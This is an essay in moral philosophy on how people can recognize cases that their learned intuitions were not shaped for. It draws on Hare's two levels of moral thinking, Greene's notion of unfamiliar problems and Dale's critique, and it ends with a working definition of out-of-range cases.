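# Recognizing moral situations that learned intuitions were not shaped for

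## Learned moral intuitions and Hare's problem of the new case

A moral intuition is a moral judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Someone who hears that a nurse has been stealing from patients knows at once that this is wrong, and works out the reasons later if asked. Such judgments feel different from tastes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* contrasts the thought that murder is wrong with the thought that one likes chocolate.

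Genes, culture and personal experience all shape these judgments. Evolution probably accounts for the ones that appear early in life and in nearly every society, such as tenderness toward infants and anger at cheats. Culture supplies rules about debt, marriage, property and the treatment of strangers. Parents pass these rules on to their children, and unlike a mutation, a rule can spread through most of a group at the same time. Personal experience also corrects people's judgments, for example when a joke hurts someone or a friend never forgives a broken confidence.

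All of this learning comes from particular cases. People get their sense of what honesty requires from the lies and admissions they have encountered, mostly within the fairly narrow confines of family, school and work. An intuition's *training range*, as the term is used here, is the kinds of cases that formed it. The phrase adapts a term from machine learning, where a program learns from training data. Intuitions tend to work well within their training range because experience has had the chance to correct them there.

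An *out-of-range case* is one in which the conditions that made a learned response reliable no longer hold, however ordinary the case looks. Plato's *Republic* contains an old example. A man is keeping weapons for a friend, who goes mad and then asks for them back. People learn to return what belongs to others through many dealings with owners in their right mind. This request looks like any other, but it depends on the owner's sanity, which nobody needed to check before. Out-of-range cases are close to what the psychologist Joshua Greene calls *unfamiliar* problems, those with which people have inadequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience.

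The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) argued that new cases call for a different kind of thinking from intuition. He said much less about how people can recognize a new case, which is difficult because an intuition may feel as strong as usual even in a situation it was not shaped for.

### Two levels of moral thinking

Hare (1978) approached the problem through conflicts of duty in *Moral Conflicts*, a lecture at Utah State University. In one example, a father has promised his children a picnic on the river when a lifelong friend from Australia arrives in Oxford for one afternoon, hoping to see the colleges. The father thinks he ought to keep his promise and also ought to show his friend round, but he cannot do both. In a graver example, a traveler smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his baggage is quite sure he ought to lie to the guards about what is in the trunk, yet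 he feels guilty when he does. Hare was glad of the guilt because he thought someone who could lie without a twinge, even here, would be a morally worse person.

Hare divided moral thinking into two levels to explain how people can be convinced that an act is right and still feel that it is wrong. At the *intuitive level*, people judge by fairly simple general principles they have learned from upbringing and experience, such as keeping promises and telling the truth. These principles are more than rules of thumb, because a well-brought-up person who breaks a promise feels compunction, while a navigator who drops a rule of thumb feels nothing. At the *critical level*, people set the learned principles aside and reason out what is best for everyone the act affects. Hare had already distinguished the two levels in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* (1976), where he called them level 1 and level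 2, and he developed the distinction at length in *Moral Thinking* (1981).

In critical thinking, the thinker describes the situation without naming anyone, so that the description would fit any situation exactly like it. He then asks what judgment he could accept for all such situations, including those in which he is in each of the other people's positions. Hare concluded that the thinker will therefore accept only the judgment that is best overall for everyone involved. *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition* (Berkey 2012), a review of the philosopher Gary Varner's book of the same title, which defends Hare, includes a small example from *Moral Thinking*. A driver wants to park where someone has left a bicycle. Moving it would inconvenience its owner slightly, much less than parking elsewhere would inconvenience the driver. If she counts both people's wishes as though they were her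 own, she moves the bicycle.

The principles at the two levels also differ in how specific they can be. An intuitive principle has to be general enough to cover many situations that share a few salient features, while a critical principle can include every relevant detail of a case, so long as it refers to no particular individual. Critical thinking can therefore in theory deal with any new case, because a sufficiently specific principle can take account of whatever distinguishes that case from earlier ones.

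Hare invented two characters to represent the extremes of moral thinking. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. When he meets a novel situation, he takes in all its properties at once, including the consequences of each possible act, and frames a principle for it on the spot, so he does not need intuitions. The prole, named after those in Orwell's *1984*, cannot think critically even when he has time, and has to take his principles from other people by education or imitation. Nobody is simply one or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that the two levels define roles that each person learns to alternate between, not two castes. The problem of the new case arises for everybody in between, because an archangel would always know what to do and a prole would never question the case.

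### The argument from new situations

In the 1978 lecture, Hare argues that intuitive principles are useful only if people can learn them and use them again. Nobody can learn a principle beyond a certain complexity, even in the way one learns a skill without being able to put it into words. Later situations resemble earlier ones only in their main features, so a principle that fitted the first situation in every detail would not help in the second. Hare asks the reader to imagine driving after forgetting everything about it, and deciding afresh at each moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

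Hare's opponents here were existentialists and advocates of situational ethics, who liked to say that no two situations and no two people are ever exactly alike. Hare agreed. Sometimes the differences between a new situation and earlier ones affect what one ought to do, and then the principles people learned from the earlier ones may not suit the new one. Somebody therefore has to decide whether they do. People cannot avoid this question when two principles conflict, since they cannot follow both, but if it arises there it can arise anywhere, and Hare called it "mere intellectual sloth" to pretend otherwise. Later in the lecture he adds that, because the world is so varied, people will meet cases in which they would go wrong by following a principle even though it conflicts with no other.

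Hare argued that a further intuition could not settle whether a learned principle suits a new case. Intuitions come from upbringing and past decisions, and their fitness for the new case is what is in doubt, so consulting them about it is "viciously circular". Even a person's sense that the new case is just like the old ones was learned from the old ones. Hare held that the question requires critical thinking, which makes no appeal to moral intuitions. In *Essays on bioethics* (1993), he applied the point to abortion, writing that people's intuitions on the subject reflect the principles of those who most influenced them, and that we should ask what the intuitions ought to be.

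History lends some support to the charge of circularity. John Harsanyi, an economist whose essay appears next to Hare's 1976 paper in a later collection, observed that most people who grew up in warlike, slave-holding or caste societies claimed to have a clear moral intuition that their society's practices were justified. If they had checked that intuition against their other intuitions, which came from the same upbringing, many would presumably have reached the same conclusion.

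A critic can reply that people never doubt all their intuitions at once, so they can test the one they doubt against the ones they still trust. Many philosophers recommend a version of this called *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit. Hare complained that its defenders don't clearly explain how to weigh the two against each other, and that if a case is described in enough detail, some prejudice will always be available to support the preferred answer. He is objecting to the lack of a clear method, which doesn't prove that every such test is circular. If a new case differs from the old ones in only one respect, intuitions that never depended on that respect may still be good evidence. But identifying those intuitions requires reasoning about where each one came from and what it relied on.

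The argument that a new case requires reasoning does not depend on Hare's utilitarian account of how to reason about it. Berkey finds Hare's derivation of utilitarianism from the logic of moral words unconvincing, because some non-utilitarian prescriptions seem just as capable of applying universally. Hare himself held that a clear-headed Kantian could agree with him about the two levels of moral thinking.

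Hare makes the same point in other writings. In the 1976 paper, he imagines an archangel who has to bring up ordinary children. The archangel implants good general principles in them, because they will lack the time, information and self-mastery to reason everything out. He also teaches them, as far as they are able, to think as he does. They will need to think this way when their principles conflict, which Hare expected to happen rarely. More rarely still, they will need to do so when no principles conflict but something highly unusual about the case makes them wonder whether the principles are fit to deal with it. Above all, they will need to do so when choosing which principles to teach the next generation, because the principles should change as the environment changes.

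Hare's 1981 book, *Moral Thinking*, keeps these occasions for critical thinking. In a thesis on the book, *Hare and Moral Thinking*, Lebon reports that a person must do some critical thinking if the situation is new to him or if his principles conflict, and must at some stage in life use it to criticize the principles he finds himself with. Varner's list of occasions, as Berkey gives it, includes "novel cases", conflicts between rules, and the assessment of the rules themselves.

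In Berkey's summary of Varner, a novel case is one that the rules do not cover, so they offer no guidance. A person who looks for an answer and finds none has at least some warning. Hare's 1976 wording also includes cases that the rule covers but answers wrongly, which are harder to recognize. For example, the duty to give back what belongs to others applies to the mad friend's weapons, but returning them would be wrong.

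### Novelty as a reason to discount intuitions

Hare also used novelty to defend utilitarianism against its critics. They usually describe a case in which the greatest total good requires something dreadful, and count the reader's revulsion as evidence against the theory. In one such case, a sheriff can prevent a mass lynching by hanging a man he knows to be innocent, and nobody will ever find out. In a story by Bernard Williams, a traveler in a South American town comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the others if the traveler shoots one himself. If he declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill them all.

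Hare accepted that people would feel revulsion but denied that it refutes anything. He held that common intuitions are sound precisely because they give acceptable results in common cases. A good upbringing makes killing an innocent person repugnant, even in a bizarre case where it happens to be right. He noted that Williams himself seemed at least to contemplate that the traveler might be right to shoot. Hare gave the same reply in his 1976 paper about an imaginary Nazi so fanatical that his desire to be rid of Jews outweighs all the suffering that satisfying it would cause. He wrote that anyone who appeals to the ordinary person's judgment of this case is appealing to intuitions that "were not designed to deal" with it.

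Hare used seat belts to illustrate why he thought it rational to keep a principle that is known to fail sometimes. Suppose, using his illustrative figures, that belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5 percent, as when a car catches fire and an unconscious driver would otherwise have been thrown clear. A person who wants to escape injury should weigh the effect in each sort of case by how often that sort occurs, and should therefore wear the belt. Let *b* be the average benefit of the belt in the common collisions and *h* the average harm in the rare ones. Wearing the belt is the better policy as long as 0.95*b* is greater than 0.05*h*, or equivalently, as long as the harm is less than nineteen times the benefit. People who fix their attention on the burning car forget the frequencies, and Hare accused novelists of the same mistake.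 He thought D. H. Lawrence made marriages in which fidelity leads to misery look like everyday occurrences, and so persuaded the public to give up a principle without asking how common such marriages are.

The calculation suits a driver who has to decide before setting out, without knowing what kind of collision he will have. A driver who could foresee the fire would unbuckle. Part of the case for sticking to the rule is therefore that people cannot identify the exceptions in advance, and that part weakens as they get better at it. The percentages also come from particular cars and roads, so someone driving a vehicle of a wholly different design cannot rely on them.

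Both of Hare's uses of novelty assume that an intuition deserves trust in the sort of cases that shaped it. They differ in who knows that the case is unusual. In the sheriff's story, the author stipulates that the sheriff knows the man's innocence will never come to light ("do not ask me how", Hare remarks). A real sheriff would have to work out for himself that his case is an exception, and a frightened or ambitious man would find that conclusion convenient. Hare warned that people easily "cook" their critical thinking to suit their own interests, for example by exaggerating the good that a lie would do and overlooking its indirect harms.

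Varner extends this warning to the Transplant Case, in which a doctor can save five patients by killing a healthy person for his organs. If the story stipulates all the consequences, Hare's theory implies that the doctor should kill him. But Berkey reports Varner as arguing that a doctor in a real hospital would know too little for critical thinking about any such plan ever to be reasonable. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to start reasoning when a case is new. Someone who believes he has met an exception to a good rule has reason both to think harder and to suspect that he has misread an ordinary case.

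### The question Hare set aside

Hare explicitly asked when a person should leave the intuitive level. He answered that it depends on how closely the person resembles the archangel or the prole, in general or on the particular occasion, so people have to know themselves to judge how far they can trust their own reasoning. He went no further because he considered this "not a philosophical question". He made a similar argument in his 1976 paper, where he wrote that some people are more in danger of being too rigid, and others of abandoning good principles too readily. Hare placed himself in the second group and thought that no philosopher could tell each person which danger was theirs.

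This is sensible advice about thinkers, but it doesn't address what about a case should make them doubt the usual rule. Two people may be equally clear-headed and honest about their weaknesses, yet only one may see that something in the situation undermines the rule. Self-knowledge doesn't explain that difference. People can feel it when principles conflict. When a case is out of range but involves no conflict, Hare says only that something unusual about it "prompts the question" whether the principles fit. He doesn't explain what would prompt the question or why anyone would notice. He could leave this unexplained because he expected such cases to be very rare, but that expectation is open to dispute.

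Williams raised a different objection, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that Hare treats moral responses as a mechanism for producing the best outcome under confusing conditions, when they are really "a way of seeing the situation". He added that a person cannot see a situation this way and at the same time see it in the archangel's way, where only the satisfaction of preferences matters. Hare had anticipated something similar in *Moral Thinking*, where he wrote that a commander in battle can think at once about tactical detail, the aim of victory and the principles he learned with his trade. The comparison makes it plausible that people can keep both levels of thought going together, but it does less to answer Williams's point about seeing. If upbringing shapes how a situation looks, and not only how people respond to it, someone may mistake an out-of-range case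 for an ordinary one before any question about principles comes up.

### Intuitive rules as a trained network

According to Berkey, Varner thinks a connectionist model describes intuitive thinking better than the classical picture, in which a person deduces a verdict from a stated rule and the facts. A connectionist model is a network of simple units, loosely patterned on nerve cells, that learns from examples. The idea that moral knowledge works this way goes back to Andy Clark and Paul Churchland, two philosophers of cognitive science.

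Churchland (1998) explains how such a network learns. It has layers of units, joined by connections of varying strength. Before training, every input produces only noise in the middle layer. During training, the network receives many examples, and its connections are adjusted slightly in response to its errors. This gradually divides the possible patterns of activity in the middle layer into regions. In a network that learned to recognize faces, one region represented faces and another represented everything else. The region for faces was further divided into male and female, and each of these contained hot spots for particular people whose photographs had been among the examples. At the center of each region is a *prototype*, the pattern that represents a typical instance.

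Churchland proposes that human brains sort conduct in the same way. On his account, actions divide into the morally significant and the insignificant, the significant ones into bad and praiseworthy, and the bad ones into lying, cheating, betraying, stealing and so on. Over years of repeated examples, a child learns a prototype of cheating instead of a definition. Churchland rightly labels his diagram of this moral space conjectural, since his evidence comes from small artificial networks and from patients with brain damage. After a brain infection, one of these patients, known as Boswell, could no longer recognize hostile emotions in people's faces and made up innocent explanations for pictures of violent scenes. Such patients show that moral perception depends on particular parts of the brain, but not that healthy brains store moral categories as regions around a prototype.

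Still, the model fits Hare's own description fairly well. Hare accepted that people can know principles they cannot recite, and he called what they learn "reaction-patterns". In 1976 he wrote that experience may make a person's principles too complex to put into words. In a later paper, *Rules*, Churchland draws a comparison with piano and chess, where writing down a set of rules that would produce a master is extremely difficult. Churchland adds that no living creature could search through all its rules for the relevant ones in time to act.

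A network's training examples limit what it can learn. Churchland writes that if they come from a narrow or skewed sample, the resulting categories will misrepresent the domain and lead to failures. His example is young people from harsh surroundings, who may learn perfectly well but acquire prototypes that work there and fail in society at large. A trained network usually assimilates an unfamiliar input to the nearest prototype it has, and Churchland believes that people have the same strong tendency. Only an input that resembles none of the prototypes comes out as noise. A situation that resembles two of them may activate both, which is how he explains moral ambiguity and the experience of being torn. In this case the model reproduces the conflicts that Hare relied on to make people think. A new situation that resembles only one prototype activates that one alone, and the person simply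 sees a debt, a promise or a theft.

In *Word and Action*, Clark (2000) accepts that skill built from examples supports much human expertise, but argues that moral reasoning depends on the interplay between such skill and rules put into words. Churchland's reply, *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition*, welcomes the point and describes language and social institutions as scaffolding that extends what the brain's wordless mechanisms can do. Words matter to Hare's problem because a prototype does not come with a statement of which cases it fits. Once someone states the rule that people should give back what belongs to others, a listener can ask whether it holds when the owner has gone mad.

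## What makes a case novel in the way that matters

A listener who asks whether the rule still holds when the owner has gone mad has picked out one difference among many. The owner may also have grown a beard since he left the weapons, but nobody would think that mattered. No two situations are exactly alike, so if every difference called for critical thinking, people would have to reason out everything they did. An account of moral novelty therefore has to explain why only some differences make a learned response less reliable.

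### Greene's unfamiliar* problems

The best-known account comes from the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick, often emotional responses, and the manual mode is slow, conscious reasoning. Greene argues that automatic settings work well only when trial and error has shaped them. That experience can come from distant ancestors, whose descendants inherit a readiness to fear snakes. It can also come from a culture, which can teach people to fear guns even if no gun has ever hurt them, or from a person's own life, as when a child touches a hot stove.

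Greene defines an unfamiliar* problem as one "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". People may have heard about such a problem all their lives, so the asterisk marks a technical sense. Greene thinks it would be a "cognitive miracle" if anyone had reliably good instincts about such problems. Under his *No Cognitive Miracles Principle*, people who face unfamiliar* moral problems should therefore rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning. He considers the principle powerful because, together with facts about psychology, it offers moral guidance "while presupposing nothing about what is morally good or bad". He also accepts the odd corollary that people whose emotional responses are damaged or missing, perhaps including psychopaths, can be expected to make better decisions than healthy people in some cases.

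Greene's examples include climate change, global poverty, global terrorism and bioethics, all recent by the standards of evolution. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill, discussing Greene's argument in his lecture slides on *Cognitive Miracles*, compares some 12,000 generations of hunting and gathering with about 240 in which cities have existed.

Greene also strongly suspects that the trolley dilemmas belong on the list. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone pushes a very large stranger off a footbridge into its path, killing him. Most people judge that pushing him is wrong, yet most judge it permissible to throw a switch that diverts the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. According to Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, Greene thinks people can make an educated guess that a problem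 is unfamiliar* if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if they disagree about what to do without seeming to disagree about the facts. Greene classes both trolley cases as unfamiliar* on one or both of these grounds.

The definition is part of a larger argument. Greene holds that automatic emotional responses mainly support judgments about rights and duties, such as the refusal to push, while conscious reasoning mainly supports judgments in favor of the best overall consequences. He concludes that if many important moral problems are unfamiliar*, people who face them should give more weight to consequences. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but the definition can still be useful to them if it identifies a real class of problems.

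### Dale's critique

In *Neurons and normativity* (2020), Michael Dale, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, considers several readings of the definition, finds that none holds up, and recommends giving up the concept.

Dale first asks how much experience is enough. Greene had used learning to drive as an example of an unfamiliar* problem, because a beginner has never driven and evolution cannot have prepared anyone for it. Dale replies that beginners can already judge distances, track moving objects, coordinate hand and eye, and read signs. Most have ridden in cars since childhood, played with toy ones and heard adults talk about traffic. If culture can teach people to fear guns, which are also a recent invention, it can presumably teach them something about cars. No problem is entirely old, either. People have always had to deal with disease, but each decision about a sick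 person depends on that person's history and finances and on the medicine of the day. Every problem mixes old and new elements, so "unfamiliar*" cannot mean either "containing nothing old" or "containing something new".

Dale is right about the mixture, but Greene wrote "inadequate", and experience can be inadequate without being absent. A British driver who takes her own car to France finds almost everything the same as at home, except that traffic keeps to the right. That one change makes her habit of glancing right before stepping off the curb dangerous. If she stays in Britain and buys a car with an unfamiliar dashboard, gearbox and engine, she meets many more new elements but soon copes with them. Whether old habits will work in a new problem therefore depends on which elements are new and what the habits relied on, rather than on the number of new elements.

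Dale suggests a better reading, in which people know the parts of an unfamiliar* problem but not the combination, much as builders may use familiar materials to make a car of a new design. In *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, Butterfill considers the same possibility for the footbridge dilemma. Few people have stood on such a bridge, but most know something about trust and betrayal, about using others or being used, and about choices with no entirely good option. To show that the dilemma is familiar, someone would need to identify its key components, show that people have experience of each, and show that combining them introduces nothing unfamiliar. Nobody has done this for the footbridge dilemma, so Greene's "strong suspicion" about it and the opposite view are both still only suspicions.

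On Dale's improved reading, a problem is unfamiliar* if the combination is new enough to require effortful thought. Even routine decisions take some effort, so this definition needs a threshold. Dale considers whether brain imaging could supply one, such as a certain amount of activity in the regions that Greene and his colleagues associate with conscious reasoning. He points out that brain regions do not divide neatly between reasoning and emotion. The posterior cingulate cortex, which was active when people made judgments in favor of the best consequences, is mainly associated with emotion. The inferior parietal lobe appears on Greene's lists for both reasoning and emotion. Dale finds that other research links only one of the six regions on the emotional list to emotion alone. He allows that neuroscience may one day identify the point at which a problem becomes unfamiliar*, but it cannot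 do so yet.

This is a good objection to using effort as the measure, but effort would be a poor measure even if scientists could observe it directly. Long division takes effort from people who have done it for years. Handing back the mad friend's weapons might take none, which is what makes the case dangerous. Greene's definition concerns whether the experience behind a response was good enough, and someone who lacks that experience may still respond with ease.

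The lack of a sharp threshold is also less damaging than Dale suggests. No particular number of lost hairs turns a man bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not. In the same way, a vague boundary between familiar* and unfamiliar* problems could still leave clear cases on each side. Dale concedes that familiarity comes in degrees, and says that a professional bioethicist who specializes in end-of-life treatment differs only in degree from a woman who has read a handful of books about her own options. The No Cognitive Miracles Principle requires only differences of degree, because Greene tells people to rely less on automatic responses and more on reasoning, which they can do in proportion to how poor their experience is.

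However, this reply defends only the concept, not Greene's list. If climate change and global poverty are borderline cases for most people, it doesn't help Greene that other problems are clear. Dale argues that they are borderline, and that how familiar they are varies from person to person. The daughter of climate scientists may have grown up thinking about the long-term future of the earth, while her friend, a budding philosopher, has thought about future generations in general but hardly about the climate. A rich man raised to ignore posterity and a devout believer will each bring a different background. Nearly everyone has discussed climate change, abortion or terrorism at some time, whereas most people have never encountered the specialist questions of metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean. Dale concludes that no common standard could sort problems like climate change into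 familiar* and unfamiliar*.

Here Dale treats having thought about a subject as experience in Greene's sense, but Greene was writing about trial and error. The scientists' daughter has heard far more than her friend about carbon dioxide, but neither she nor anyone else has made a long series of choices about emissions and seen how each one turned out for the people it affected. The two friends may therefore be almost equally short of the experience that makes intuitions reliable. On other subjects, people do differ in this kind of experience. A nurse who has spent twenty years in a hospice has watched many families decide whether to continue treatment and has seen what happened afterwards. Her quick judgments about the next family may deserve more trust than a newcomer's.

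Such differences make familiarity relative to a person, but whether a case is familiar to a particular person can still have a definite answer. Greene makes a similar point in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), a later paper on how people learn moral intuitions. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may be well prepared for the Mediterranean and badly prepared for ice fishing in Manitoba. No one can assess that training without knowing what the learner will have to do next.

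Dale also considers a definition based on Greene's book *Moral Tribes*, which separates conflicts between a person and his own group ("Me versus Us") from conflicts between groups ("Us versus Them"). Evolution probably prepared people better for the first kind, so perhaps those are the familiar* problems. Dale replies that cultures now differ widely in their experience of dealing with outsiders, so the problem of variation returns. A simpler objection is that the division does not separate the cases of interest from the rest. The man with the weapons is dealing with a friend, and the questions of property and trust between them are as old as human society, but the usual response is still wrong.

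Dale also considers a version of Greene's view with no common standard, in which each person decides which problems are unfamiliar* to him. People would then have to judge how familiar a problem is to them while facing it. Dale doubts they can, given the evidence that people are poor judges of their own mental states and unconscious attitudes. He wonders whether they would have to ask a neuroscientist how much conscious processing their brains were doing.

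This is the most serious of the four objections for anyone who hopes to use Greene's principle. Greene offers advice about unfamiliar* problems, and people can't follow it if they can't tell which problems are unfamiliar*. The concept may still be sound, since a problem can be unfamiliar* without anyone being able to tell, just as people had fevers before they had thermometers. Butterfill's notes on *Cognitive Miracles* raise a similar difficulty. Whether a problem is unfamiliar* depends on whether past experience was adequate, and to know that, people would typically have to know something about how their fast judgments work, which they arguably don't in ethics. Butterfill still thinks people can use the principle by relying on indirect signs. If so, there must be some feature of problems that the signs indicate, and neither a list of modern topics nor an amount of effort can define it.

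### Likeness and relevance

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, an essay first published in 1970, that any two things are alike in countless respects. A promise and a parking ticket, for example, both concern the future and both fit on a sheet of paper. Saying that a new case does not much resemble the old ones therefore does not yet explain what makes it novel.

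Goodman showed that counting shared properties does not help either, because it can make everything equally similar to everything else. Take a theft, a loan, a gift and a murder, and suppose that every way of grouping them counts as a property, including "being a theft or a gift" and "being anything except a loan". The theft and the loan share every property whose group includes them both. Such a group may or may not include the gift, and may or may not include the murder, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 shared properties. The same calculation gives four for every other pair. With *n* cases, each pair shares exactly 2 to the power *n* − 2 properties.

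People avoid this absurd result by treating some properties as more important than others, and which ones they choose depends on their purposes. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker may sort the bags by shape and color, the pilot cares about weight, and the passengers care about who owns each bag and where it is going. No sorting is the correct one independent of a purpose. A claim that one moral case resembles another is therefore incomplete until someone explains how the cases are alike and why those similarities matter.

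In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), the Harvard philosopher Selim Berker examined an earlier argument by Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer. They had claimed that people's emotional resistance to pushing the stranger responds to whether a harm is "up close and personal". They took this factor to be morally irrelevant and concluded that people should disregard the resistance. Berker pointed out that no brain scan could show a factor to be morally irrelevant. That requires a substantive moral judgment, and once someone has made it, the argument is just as strong without the neuroscience.

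Berker added that whether people judge a factor morally relevant may depend on how they describe it. Killing a man with one's hands seems clearly no worse in itself than killing him from a distance. But Greene's team had tried to define a "personal" harm for their experiments as one in which a person creates a new threat that seriously injures somebody, and that factor is much less clearly irrelevant. Goodman's problem therefore also arises in ethics. The same pair of cases can look alike under one description and different under another, and choosing which description to use requires a moral judgment.

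This casts doubt on Greene's claim that his principle presupposes nothing about good and bad. Experience is inadequate only if it fails to produce good judgments, and nobody can say that it has failed without some idea of which judgments are good. Often a modest idea is enough. People who learn to return what they have borrowed also learn roughly why, which is that owners should be able to use their property for their own purposes. Returning weapons to a man who may turn them on himself serves no purpose that he would recognize when well. Someone can see this without a general theory of ethics, using only the standard that the rule was already meant to satisfy.

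The difficulty is harder to avoid when people disagree about what a rule is for. In Greene's 2014 paper, Joe and Jane, a brother and sister separated in childhood, meet as adults, fall in love and take precautions against having children. Greene suggests that if the aversion to incest evolved to prevent birth defects, and there is no other reason to condemn the couple, people should not condemn them. Lott objects that the history of the aversion is irrelevant. Either there is a good reason to condemn all incest, which may have nothing to do with how the aversion arose, or there is none and people should stop condemning it, whatever biologists discover.

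Lott is right that an evolutionary explanation cannot by itself show that Joe and Jane did nothing wrong, but it can help us notice a fact that the aversion may have relied on. In the 2017 paper, Greene discusses a better-known pair, Mark and Julie, adult siblings who decide to sleep together once, using several forms of contraception. The philosopher Peter Railton had defended people's disgust by saying that the two were playing Russian roulette with their relationship. Greene accepts this point, with limits. Contraception makes the biological evidence unrepresentative of the couple's situation, but any cultural experience of how sex affects sibling relationships would still apply to them. An intuition can depend on several conditions, and a new case may remove one without removing the others.

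### Rare cases and changed verdicts

The word "novel" is used for two things that are distinct in probability theory. Let *x* be the features of a case that a person takes in, and *y* the right verdict on it. P(*x*) is the share of all cases that have those features, so it measures how common that kind of case is. P(*y* given *x*) is the share of cases with those features in which that verdict is right, so it measures how dependably those features indicate the verdict.

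A case may be novel because P(*x*) was close to zero in the person's training range, so he has hardly ever seen anything like it. Or it may be novel because P(*y* given *x*) has changed, so features that used to go with one verdict now often go with another. Either can happen without the other. Greene comes close to the second idea in the 2017 paper when he writes that intuitions do poorly if actions have different consequences from those they had where people acquired the intuitions.

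The link can change while the case looks the same, as some invented figures show. Suppose *x* is an owner asking for his weapons back and *y* is the verdict that the keeper should return them, which is always right if the owner is sane and always wrong if he is not. In ordinary life, perhaps 999 in 1,000 owners who ask are sane, so P(*y* given *x*) is 0.999, and a keeper who learns to return weapons automatically will go wrong once in 1,000 times. He then takes a job looking after the belongings of psychiatric patients, where only 600 in 1,000 are well enough to have their weapons back. The requests sound the same, but P(*y* given *x*) has fallen to 0.6, so his habit now fails 400 times in 1,000.

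This example involves a change in how often a *background condition* holds. A background condition is a fact about the world that held throughout the training range and on which an intuition's reliability depended. Right and wrong have not changed, since it was never right to arm a man who had lost his reason. The keeper never learned to consider the owner's sanity because it hardly ever varied. If he begins to notice it, he has in effect added a feature to *x*. "An insane owner asks for his weapons" then becomes a rare kind of case whose verdict has always been the same, rather than part of a common kind whose verdict has changed. Hare's archangel, who takes in every property of a situation at once, would therefore never meet a changed verdict. Human beings do because they judge by only a few features.

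Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of case.

| | The learned link still holds | The learned link no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| **The case looks ordinary** | A friend asks for the return of a book she lent | A small convenience does harm that is spread over millions of people |
| **The case looks strange** | A thief empties a bank account with a device nobody has seen before | Adult siblings raised apart use reliable contraception (if the taboo rests only on the danger to children) |

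The borrowed book is novel in neither way, and the theft is novel only in its means. Berker quotes Singer asking what moral difference it makes whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in one that became possible only two hundred years ago. Singer's answer was "none", and the same holds for stealing. The owner still loses what is hers without agreeing to it, so people who condemn the theft at once don't need to reconsider just because they don't understand the device. The siblings case is novel in both ways, but only if the condition in brackets holds. A reader who accepts Railton's remark about relationships may want to move the case to the left in the table, which would be an example of Berker's point.

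The small convenience is the hardest of the four to recognize. Most people learn to judge whether an act is harmful by looking for someone it hurts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an act adds one in a billion to the risk of death of everyone it reaches. In a village of 200 people, it would cause one death for every five million times someone did it, and the villagers could reasonably ignore it. If it reaches 100 million people, it causes one death for every ten times. In both places, the person doing it sees nobody nearby harmed. This way of judging harm depends on the background condition that an act's effects stay nearby.

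Climate change seems to have this structure, though philosophers dispute what follows. In *Climate Change as a three part ethical problem*, Ewan Kingston examines a disagreement between Dale Jamieson and Stephen Gardiner. Jamieson has claimed that conventional ethical concepts about people's duties to one another are inadequate for understanding the duty to respond to climate change. Gardiner replies that climate change is a clear case of ethical responsibility, and that the failure of institutions to respond creates a political problem that has some precedent. Part of this disagreement disappears if we separate the principle from the quick judgment. The principle that people should not endanger others for a trivial benefit may cover emissions, as Gardiner's view suggests, but the habit of looking around to see whether anyone has been hurt may be useless for applying it.

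Anyone who uses strangeness as the warning sign will therefore make two kinds of mistakes. He will raise a *false alarm* over the theft, which his learned response would have handled well. The small convenience will be a *missed case*, because his learned response gets it wrong and he doesn't notice.

Butterfill's notes help explain why strange cases are so often harmless. He compares moral judgment with people's quick sense of how objects move, which seems to follow something like impetus theory, the old idea that a push gives an object a supply of force that gradually runs out. The theory is false, but it yields fast predictions without having to work out friction and air resistance. Humans evolved without seeing animated cartoons, yet someone watching one for the first time can easily follow how things move. Butterfill's slides give a similar example, in which viewers see only moving points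 of light. Fast judgments come out right in these unfamiliar* cases because the principles behind the judgments still apply.

He also considers a less comforting explanation of cartoons, that the viewer's expectations may not work there at all. Artists design cartoons to suit those expectations, and they may merely have selected the cases in which a wrong answer produces the effect they want. This possibility matters for ethics because people design some moral situations too. A swindler who makes his request look like a friend's call for help relies on the victim's learned response in much the same way. A smooth fit between an old response and a new case is therefore evidence that the response's principle still holds, but only if nobody has arranged the fit.

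Butterfill also asks what experience has to be adequate *for*. If it has to be adequate for learning about situations of the same type, cartoons are unfamiliar* to a first-time viewer, and Greene is wrong to expect poor judgments about them. If it only has to be adequate for judging those situations correctly, cartoons are familiar*, but then people cannot tell which problems are unfamiliar* from how recent or bizarre they are. The second reading fits Greene's purpose better. It makes his principle nearly true by definition, so the only difficulty left is finding out what a learned response relies on.

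### A working definition

An *out-of-range case* for one of a person's learned responses is a case where a background condition that the response's reliability depended on no longer holds. The weapons case is out of range for the habit of returning property, because that habit's reliability depended on the owner being sane. The case is well within range for another response most people have learned, which is not to give weapons to dangerous people. Greene's topics also need to be assessed one response at a time. "Climate change" is too broad to be in or out of range, but the judgment that a short drive harms nobody is narrow enough to examine.

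A response may still be right by chance out of range, but the definition concerns whether anyone has reason to rely on it. The boundary of a training range will often be vague, because background conditions can weaken by degrees, as when an owner is confused on some days and lucid on others. Berker's point also still applies, since "reliability" means reliability in reaching right verdicts. People who disagree about what a rule is for will sometimes disagree about whether a case is out of range, and they will have to settle that by moral argument.

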